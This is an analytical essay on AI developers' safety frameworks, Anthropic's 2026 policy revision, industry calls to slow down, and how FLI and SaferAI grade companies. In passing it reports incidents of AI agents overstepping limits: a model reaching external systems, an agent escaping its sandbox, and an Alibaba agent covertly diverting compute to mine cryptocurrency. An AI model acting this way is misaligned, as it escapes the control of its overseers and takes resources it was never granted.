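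Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, changed the structure.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | No general promise; delays depend on what competitors are doing |
| Safeguards for stronger models | Requirements for Anthropic | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry |
| Security against state-level attackers | Required at a later level | Recommended for the whole industry |
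| Automated AI research | A written case for safety once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold; the case is a recommendation |
| Existing weapons safeguards (ASL-3) | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
| Main public documents | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

Anthropic argued that the risk to society depends on every developer, and that if the careful ones stop, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry ought to do. It also kept most of its earlier oversight measures, such as a Responsible Scaling Officer, a channel for anonymous complaints, and a yearly outside check on whether it had followed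 its own procedures.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research used to be a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. On February 10, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold, but warned that it was getting harder to be confident of that. Two weeks later, it changed the threshold to a model that could squeeze two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A sceptic could reasonably say that Anthropic moved the threshold as its models reached it. In Anthropic's favour, it had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, and it released the report for Opus 4.6 the same day it made its judgement.

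#### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

The Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic promises to report on its progress but does not treat the goals as hard commitments. The goals include recording all critical AI development in one place and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Another is to become better at breaking Anthropic's own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty. By April 2026 the company had met two goals, completing an internal report on data retention and launching some ambitious security projects. Launching projects is a fairly easy goal to meet, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

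A Risk Report goes further than a system card because Anthropic has to assess the overall danger and explain why the benefits justify it. The reports cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. If Anthropic wants to proceed partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must describe how it compares with those rivals and what it has done to press for regulation. The report must then be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help oversee the company.

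Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic tried outside review before it was required, when METR reviewed part of the first Risk Report. METR writes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, and that the section relied substantially on evidence the public cannot see. In April Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewer.

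#### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic also promised to respond when its rivals do well. In addition to the promise to delay if Anthropic is clearly in the lead, its policy covers two situations.

- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and will delay its own models until it can.
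- If one competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Williams and Freund welcome the promise about individual safeguards as support for a race to the top and hope that other companies will copy it. It is about as close as any company has come to writing that idea into its rules. But it binds Anthropic to match other companies' safeguards only where doing so is not too burdensome, and Anthropic already had the most reason to copy those. The promise that involves a real delay applies only if every relevant competitor is careful, so one reckless company is enough to release Anthropic from it.

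Williams and Freund point out that the starting position has also changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were lax. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. This change matters when companies cannot see much of each other's work. Two developers may each be willing to be strict if the other is, but have no way to find out. They will stay strict if both start that way and need evidence of laxity to relax, but they will stay lax if both start lax and need strong evidence of strictness to improve. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Risk Reports could help if rivals published them too.

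### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic assessed its own record in the post introducing the new version. It had hoped the policy would force the company itself to take safeguards seriously, start a race to the top, build agreement about when AI had become dangerous, and lead to joint action with governments before the hardest safeguards were required. It counts the first two as successes, citing its implementation of ASL-3 at reasonable cost and the spread of frameworks to companies and legislatures. The other two went badly because the thresholds were too ambiguous to persuade anyone that a line had been crossed, and governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

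Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet. It rejected this option because it would have undermined the point of the policy. The decision is to Anthropic's credit, since few outsiders would have noticed, though an easy standard would also have drawn criticism.

Karnofsky's defence is more personal and less apologetic. He had pushed for the change for about a year and was enthusiastic about nearly all of it. He says these policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that might later become law, and to build a shared understanding of the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never a core aim. He thinks the implied promise to pause had started to undermine these aims. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop, perhaps for years,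 so there was enormous pressure to find that the model had not. He felt that pressure, though he does not believe the company made any unreasonable decisions.

He also found the more distant goals useless for planning. Staff could work hard on ASL-3 because it was difficult but achievable, but protecting a model against the best-resourced governments within a couple of years was so far out of reach that people either tried things that were unlikely to work or carried on as before. He doubts that one company stopping on its own would have caused useful alarm. The evidence is unclear, but he expects that a company that paused would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He doesn't rule out a pause in other circumstances, and in April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the policy confirming that it can still pause whenever it sees fit.

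Critics of the change mostly object to what Anthropic let people believe. Some say that employees repeatedly described the policy to them as binding, and that people relied on this when deciding where to work. These critics saw the if-then promise as the whole point of the policy, and they argue that a company which can rewrite a commitment when it becomes hard to keep has not made a commitment. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that the promise was firm, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. He replies that the company could always revise the policy, and he has asked for specific examples of who promised what to whom.

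The texts partly support each side. In 2023 Anthropic plainly committed to pausing, with an exception so extreme that a reader could fairly ignore it, so the critics' case is strong for that period. From October 2024 the exception was broad enough to cover the situation Anthropic now describes, and a close reader could have seen that the promise depended on rivals. But few people read such exceptions closely, and Williams and Freund find that Anthropic failed to correct the common impression that the pause was binding.

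Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research group, were at first rather negative about the new version but became more positive as they studied it. They had already thought an actual pause was unlikely. In their view, keeping the promise and then using the exception would have been worse than dropping it, because Anthropic would have had a motive to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible sign that the company thought the danger was serious, and a Risk Report that admits to unacceptable risk while justifying release would not get the same reaction. They also think that Anthropic is still mostly assessing itself, and that if collective action is the problem, it should be lobbying harder for regulation.

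Karnofsky also used to think that companies would compete over the wording of their policies, and that better wording would lead to better conduct. He now expects companies with committed staff to do good work under fairly loose policies, and other companies to match the parts of that work they can see. If he is right, the twelve frameworks matter less than we might assume from their number, and we would expect to see Anthropic's rivals copying its Risk Reports.

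### How rivals responded

In March 2026, Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier developer yet explained its decisions to proceed in the structured way that Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. The new document OpenAI published in May was about complying with the law, which requires some of the same information. Legal duties may therefore lead companies across the industry to publish something like Risk Reports, even if they don't set out to follow Anthropic's example.

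It is harder to tell whether other companies used Anthropic's revision as an excuse to loosen their own rules. By July the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their commitments to pause. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined frameworks across the industry.

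Axios mentions no company that cited Anthropic's revision as its reason. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had added their clauses about competitors a year before version 3.0, so they cannot have been following that version. They could have been following Anthropic's broader exception of October 2024, which came before both. It is still reasonable to fear that rivals would loosen their frameworks because Anthropic did, but the dates fit equally well with several companies concluding at about the same time that they did not want to be bound.

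### From pausing alone to pacing together

By mid-2026, people inside the companies were asking for a way for everyone to slow down at once, which the frameworks had never provided. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200 and included senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, were among those who signed.

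They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", that competition stopped any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together did not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not call for a pause. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to begin designing the tools without waiting for the government.

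Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also discussed a "need" to slow down. The headline's description of a prisoner's dilemma is right only if every important company would prefer a joint slowdown to a race. The signatures suggest that many people at the leading companies would. They are weaker evidence about the companies just behind, which Karnofsky suspects would welcome a rival's pause.

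OpenAI then paused some of its own work twice. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that teaches a model through trial and reward, after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was also preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, so if OpenAI's models had reached that level, according to the headline, the August pause was roughly what the framework called for. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to contain it.

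Both pauses followed failures at OpenAI, so they are weak evidence that a company will stop because of a danger it only predicts. But they show that a leading developer can halt important work without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI later described the September pause as having "a real competitive cost", and used it to argue that shared rules should keep cautious companies from falling behind. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki, who had written earlier that month that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously.

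#### A limit based on predicting text

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. But it would have developers show that adequate safeguards are in place before going past each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. This is the familiar if-then commitment, except that companies would share the "if" condition instead of each writing its own, as they do now.

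Developers need a common measure to agree on a limit on capability, and Pachocki had suggested perplexity a few days before. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the ones that came next. If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers would limit capability by agreeing not to go below a certain perplexity.

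A number like this avoids some of the trouble Anthropic had with its biology tests, where the company could not tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. But it also has to represent everything else a model can do, and it does not show at what level a model becomes dangerous. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not propose a first limit, an enforcer or a penalty, but suggested that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

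Pachocki published OpenAI's scores going back to GPT-3.5, although this would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for accepting that disadvantage and thought the measure was a good candidate to be one of several in use. On December 4, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's curve in return and offered to work on shared measures. This time OpenAI went first, and Anthropic copied it faster than any company had copied a safety framework. Each company also learned more about how close the race was. *Racing to the Precipice* presents a model in which such knowledge can make competitors less careful.

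Kaplan agreed that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. He values loss as a research tool but thinks a limit based on it has drawbacks that a complete system of pacing would need to make up for. Loss measures a model after the first stage of training, so it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning.

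In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a strict cap on perplexity. He studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of capability rose about 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the frontier would otherwise gain 10 points a year, it would still gain about 5 under the cap. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models, especially if a cap left them with no other way to compete.

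## How the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies

Competition has led companies to loosen their safety frameworks, and the AI Safety Index is meant to counteract this. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, publishes the index about twice a year. The institute hopes that making companies' practices easy to compare will put "reputational pressure" on them to meet higher standards. The Summer 2026 edition took about three months, from choosing the companies in April to publishing the grades in July.

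### Choosing the companies and gathering evidence

To choose which companies to grade, the Future of Life Institute started with the Arena leaderboard's rankings of AI models from April 11, 2026. It looked for companies that had the most capable models, or had once had them and were still investing in new ones, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model near the top, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing heavily. The index leaves out seven of the twelve companies that METR found to have safety frameworks, including Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

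Staff then collected evidence on the 37 indicators, which fall into these domains:

- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators): how well a company tests its main model for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders test it too.
- **Current harms** (9): safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks** (4): the quality of the published framework, using criteria from SaferAI.
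- **Existential safety** (4): plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability** (4): legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing** (10): openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments, and positions on regulation.

The indicators on incidents and military use are new, and the other 35 come from the previous edition.

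On April 20 the Institute emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions about things they rarely publish, such as whether their outside testers depend on them financially. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, but xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3 and sent it to the reviewers the same day.

Much of the evidence is about each company's flagship model at the time, which can affect what counts. Anthropic had run two controlled trials of how much Claude Opus 4.6 helped people with hazardous biology, but none on its successor, Opus 4.7, which was the model under review. The criticism that no company had run such trials on its flagship therefore applied to Anthropic too. Meta's Muse Spark was too new to have results in any of the four benchmark collections, so Meta's D- for current harms must be based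 on the other five indicators.

### How seven reviewers produce one grade

The reviewers include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI; Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. The Institute says it chose all seven for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They volunteered, and each graded only the domains that matched their expertise.

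For each domain, the reviewers received a grading sheet with the evidence on every company side by side. The sheet also described related laws and explained how regulation works in China, where companies make fewer voluntary promises but face more binding rules and official standards. This context doesn't settle how much credit a company deserves for obeying the law. For example, the sheet recorded that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud use watermarking because China requires it, and it recorded no watermarking at Anthropic.

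Each sheet also defines the letter grades. For risk assessment, an A requires state-of-the-art testing with independent review, and an F means there is no credible assessment. The standards are absolute, so in principle every company could get an A, or every company could get an F.

Each reviewer reads the evidence for a domain and gives each company one letter grade, without instructions from the Institute on how much each indicator should count. The Institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Every domain therefore counts for a sixth of the overall score, whether it has four indicators or ten.

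The institute publishes extracts from the reviewers' comments but keeps their individual grades confidential. Confidentiality probably makes it easier for academics to be frank about companies that may hire their students or give them access to models. But it also hides disagreement, since a C could mean everyone chose C, or half chose A and half chose F. The published comments show that reviewers sometimes differed. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers.

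### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
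| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades correspond to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and so on down to 0 for an F. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. Anthropic's six grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3. Their average is 2.55, but the Institute reports 2.66.

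The letter grades are less precise than the scores behind them. A domain average of 2.6 appears as a C+, because it falls between 2.3 and 2.7, but it still counts as 2.6 in the total. If the Institute rounded to the nearest letter, we would expect some companies' scores to be higher than the letters would give and some to be lower. All nine are higher, so the Institute appears to round down.

Rounding down is normal in grading, but it has a large effect on the headlines. The Institute announced that three companies had failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. If it had rounded to the nearest grade, only Mistral would have failed. xAI and DeepSeek would each have received a D-, OpenAI a C+, and Anthropic a B-. The Institute itself seems to have been inconsistent about rounding, because the text of the full report gives OpenAI a C+ while the table beside it gives a C.

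OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, a small enough margin for one reviewer to change the grade. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised OpenAI from a C to a B, its domain score would rise by a seventh of a point and its overall score by about 0.024, enough for a C+. The gaps of 0.38 between Anthropic and OpenAI and 0.69 between Google DeepMind and Meta are much harder to explain by one reviewer's opinion. Readers can therefore put some trust in the broad groups, but not much in a one-step difference between letter grades.

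An F is especially uninformative because it covers every score from 0 up to 0.7. Mistral's score of 0.33 means its six domain scores add up to about 2. Its D- can account for less than 1 of that, so about 1 point must come from the five domains it failed. At least one reviewer must have graded it above an F in at least one of those five, but the table doesn't show which.

### What earned credit and what lost it

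#### Conduct: safety incidents

The new indicator on major incidents records serious harm, or potential harm, involving a company's products, and how the company responded. It has no numerical score. Reviewers read an account of each case and judge it themselves.

xAI's record was the worst. In January 2026 its Grok chatbot produced sexualised images of real people on a huge scale. Researchers estimated about 3 million in less than two weeks, including some 23,000 that depicted children. The company first blamed users and then announced technical restrictions, but journalists found that people could still make such images with the separate Grok app. The Institute cites this case in explaining xAI's F for current harms.

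Alibaba Cloud fared better over its incident. During training, one of its AI agents opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processing power to mining cryptocurrency, though nobody had told it to. The company's firewall caught the activity, and the researchers described the incident in a paper. A reviewer said Alibaba had "properly addressed it". Mistral's entry differs because the company was the victim of hackers, who had stolen its source code.

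The comparison between xAI and Google DeepMind shows why it can help to let reviewers choose the weights. On average, Grok matched or beat Google's Gemini on all four benchmark collections, which are four of the nine indicators for current harms. A fixed formula with equal weights would have given xAI a good deal of credit for those results. The reviewers gave xAI an F and Google DeepMind a C, which seems reasonable given Grok's public behavior.

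According to the Institute, reviewers explicitly weighed the indicator on military use only for Anthropic. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all dropped earlier bans on military work, and xAI and Mistral actively seek it. The reviewers criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between Claude and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied the link, and the US military was still investigating. Anthropic also lost Pentagon business by refusing to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The reviewers may have been right to criticise it, but a fair comparison would have applied the same test to every company.

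#### Documents: whistleblowing policies

Whistleblowing policies get much closer scrutiny. The Institute's staff, rather than the reviewers, score each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, which are based on international standards with some additions specific to AI. They average the scores within each of five groups of items, then average the five group scores.

Anthropic scored 5.7 overall, with about 8 for its reporting channels, 7 for protecting whistleblowers, 3 for investigations, 0 for checking that the system works, and 10 for covering AI safety. It was the only company with full marks for letting anonymous staff exchange messages with investigators, but it got no marks for acknowledging reports within seven days or for letting people appeal. OpenAI scored 5.4, with full marks for prompt acknowledgement but none for anonymous two-way contact.

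Google scored 5.6, more than OpenAI, even though OpenAI publishes its whistleblowing policy and Google does not. Google had described its policy in the survey. The staff give a 0 whenever they have no information, so a company can lose marks for having a poor policy or for keeping its policy private. Mistral, which says it has a formal policy but hasn't published it or answered the survey, scored 0.5.

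A separate indicator covers what happens to people who speak out. Meta held Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook director who wrote a critical memoir, to a non-disparagement agreement. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, and she faces fines of $50,000 for each breach. Reviewers marked Meta's governance down for this, despite its score of 4.7 for the written policy.

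#### Public positions: the superintelligence statement

One indicator in the Index records who signed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only leader of a company in the Index to sign. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed. The other five companies had no signatories.

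Zhang's signature does not seem to have helped Z.ai much. The company got a D for information sharing, the same as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, and an F for existential safety. Z.ai told the Institute that it had an internal strategy for existential risk but had not published it. The reviewers apparently, and rightly, gave more weight to the lack of a published strategy than to the signature.

### Relying on what companies disclose

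The Institute acknowledges that it works mainly from public information, most of which companies control, so it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about good ones. It also acknowledges that the index omits some important topics. For example, the index does not grade how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose enough to compare.

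Disclosure can also count against a company. OpenAI told the Institute that outside testing of GPT-5.5 finished only after staff were already using the model widely. One of the Institute's four recommendations to OpenAI is to assess the risks of internal use before it begins. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not say when their outside tests finished, and neither received that recommendation. They may test earlier than OpenAI, but outsiders can't tell. A company that notices this might well disclose less in the next survey.

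The Institute also cannot check most of what companies tell it. It says it has to assume their official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation. Anthropic and Meta, for instance, both told it that most of the safeguards in their frameworks were fully in operation. Independent reviews would help test such claims, but the Institute found no sign that any of the nine companies had commissioned one to check its safety evaluations of the model under review.

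The Institute tries to compensate by using the same search methods for every company, preferring original documents to second-hand accounts, and drawing on investigative journalism for what companies would not reveal. It also publishes the survey replies so that employees or journalists who know better can contradict them, though this helps only if someone comes forward. An Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, may help more by giving graders better evidence than the companies' own statements. From 2028, it will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have followed their frameworks, and to publish a redacted report.

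### A campaigner as examiner

The Institute campaigns on the issues it grades. In 2023 it published an open letter asking developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months, and it organised the superintelligence statement. The indicator's description doesn't mention this. Companies can therefore earn credit for supporting one of the Institute's own campaigns. They can also earn credit for answering its survey, which is another of the ten indicators for information sharing.

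How much this matters depends on how the reviewers weighted the indicators. If they weighted all ten equally, moving from an F to an A on one would add 0.4 to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score. That would hardly affect Anthropic's lead. But Z.ai finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, and Z.ai had a survey response and its chief executive's signature, while Alibaba had neither. Their order could easily depend on those two indicators.

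There is a good case for using the survey as evidence, because it brings out information the public would not otherwise have. Google's whistleblowing score shows how much difference that can make. There is less reason to give separate credit for replying, since companies that reply already benefit from what they reveal. The superintelligence indicator is harder to defend. Refusing to support a ban may reflect a company's priorities, but some careful people think a ban would be unworkable or harmful, and a safety grade should not depend on agreeing with the Institute about it.

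Outside reviewers are the Institute's main protection against bias, though several of them also have strong public views. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, calls the lack of credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment that the Institute published with the grades. Russell says companies now plan to release new systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. These views don't disqualify the reviewers, and it would be hard to find experts on catastrophic risk who had no opinion about it. But a panel with more sceptics of such risk would probably have graded differently.

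The Institute's influence is probably strongest in what it chooses to measure and how high it sets the standard. Its first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse the February 2026 change to its pause commitment. Karnofsky's defence of that change is a serious argument, though it may be wrong, and the Institute treats the matter as settled. But the reviewers still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade of the nine, so they did not simply punish the company for disagreeing. Readers who distrust the Institute can also judge the evidence in the appendix for themselves, which would be much harder if it had published only the letter grades.

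### When almost everyone fails

Six of the nine companies got an F for existential safety, and the best grade was a D+. (The Institute writes that no company exceeded a C-, which is true but understates how low the grades were.) To get an A under the grading sheet, a company needs a comprehensive strategy with quantitative safeguards, such as a published limit on the chance that it loses control of its AI. The Institute found no such strategy at any company.

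The companies differ far more than these grades do. The Institute counted research publications relevant to extreme risks since 2023 and found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, 9 from Meta, 4 from Alibaba Cloud and none from the other four. Reviewers welcomed Meta's first steps to engage with the most serious risks, but Meta got the same F as DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no public strategy.

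The reviewers would presumably defend the grades by saying that a company can work hard on safety and still not be safe. One called Anthropic's plans for reducing these risks "sensible but entirely inadequate". Reviewers also doubted some of the main research methods, including interpretability, because detecting a problem in a model does not prevent it. If nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than people, giving the hardest-working company a B would signal to the public that the problem was mostly solved.

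That is a good reason for grading strictly, but strict grading makes this part of the Index less useful for encouraging competition. A company with an F might do a lot of extra work and still get an F, so it would have nothing to show customers or recruits. The low marks also don't change the order at the top. Without the existential safety grades, Anthropic would score about 2.9, OpenAI about 2.4 and Google DeepMind about 2.2.

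The Institute could keep its strict letter grades and also publish the numerical score for each domain, as it already does for the overall grade. Meta and its rivals could then see whether Meta's new work had raised its score from 0.1 to 0.6, while the letter grade would still show that 0.6 is a poor score.

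## How SaferAI and similar projects score written commitments

SaferAI leaves much less to its reviewers' judgment than the Future of Life Institute, which lets reviewers decide how much each piece of evidence should count. SaferAI reads only a company's safety framework and marks it against 65 criteria, each with a fixed weight, so readers can trace a score back to the sentences it is based on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the twelve frameworks on METR's list. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

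### A standard from older industries

SaferAI adapted its criteria from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification: whether the company covers the known dangers, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and what measurements would show that a model is getting too dangerous.
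- Risk treatment: its safeguards, the evidence that they work, and how it keeps testing them.
- Risk governance: who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who checks that staff follow the rules.

An ideal framework combines these parts into an if-then commitment with numbers. The company first states a limit, such as a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. It chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and pairs it with a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed. It then shows that meeting the standard would keep the risk below the limit, and promises to stop if it can't meet the standard.

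All twelve companies got 0% for stating their risk limit as a probability multiplied by a severity, and none got more than 10% for a numerical standard for safeguards against misuse. SaferAI calls its benchmark aspirational, because older industries had decades to develop these practices. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing companies. Anthropic's 34%, for example, doesn't mean that it has done a third of what safety requires.

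### Scoring one provision

SaferAI gives each provision 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that barely mentions the subject gets 10%, and one that deals with it moderately well but leaves important gaps gets 50%.

One criterion is how often a company repeats its tests for dangerous abilities. For full marks, a framework should schedule tests both by time (SaferAI's example is every six months) and by growth in the computing power used for training, and justify the schedule. Anthropic, the only company to specify both, got 100%. Naver got 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. OpenAI and Meta got 0%.

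This criterion, frequency, makes up 25% of the score for capability testing, and Anthropic got 100% on it. Anthropic also got 75% on a criterion worth 30%, and 50%, 10% and 50% on three worth 15% each, so its score for capability testing was 0.30 × 75 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.15 × (50 + 10 + 50) = 64%. Capability testing counts for 40% of monitoring, which is half of risk treatment, which is a quarter of the total. Anthropic's mark for frequency therefore contributed 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0125 of the total, or 1.25 of its 34 points.

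SaferAI gives lower marks for discretionary wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", because a company that says it may do something has kept its word even if it does nothing. xAI lost marks this way in August 2025, when it revised its framework and replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases with a statement that it "may notify" them. SaferAI also lowered Google DeepMind's mark after a similar change. The company's earlier framework said that it would update its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough, as testing and its understanding of threats progressed, but the next version said that they "may be updated if deemed necessary".

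Companies also have a reason to prefer the weaker wording. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, so a firmer promise that earns a better score also creates more legal risk. Stelling and colleagues accept this because they think frameworks are meant to let outsiders hold companies to account.

### The twelve results

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
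|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
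| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Peer ceiling | 51% | 75% | 54% | 28% | 47% |

Companies did best where they could borrow from ordinary corporate practice. Amazon, which runs a large cloud business, described its security measures in nearly three pages and named the encryption standards it uses. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and Long-Term Benefit Trust contributed much to its governance score. The frameworks are much weaker on problems specific to AI. The median score was 6% for measures to keep control of a model that might act against its developer's wishes. No company scored above 10% for a process to discover kinds of risk it had not already thought of.

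Some gaps would be easier to fill. All twelve companies scored 0% on whether they promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, and making that promise requires no new research.

### The peer ceiling

SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision any of the twelve had on each criterion, and called this the peer ceiling. For capability testing, the best marks are OpenAI's 90% for drawing out a model's full abilities, Anthropic's 100% for frequency, and 50%, 25% and 50% on the other three criteria. With the usual weights, these come to 71%, compared with Anthropic's 64%. The same calculation across the whole framework gives the published ceiling of 51%, one and a half times Anthropic's overall score and nearly three times the median.

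The published figure is probably a little too low. The ceiling for risk analysis is given as 28%, the same as OpenAI's score, but it should be higher because several companies beat OpenAI on criteria in that dimension. G42, for example, got 90% for describing how secure its models must be at each level of danger, while OpenAI got 10%. The study's detailed table of marks, which differs slightly from its final scores, implies a ceiling of about 39% for risk analysis and about 54% overall.

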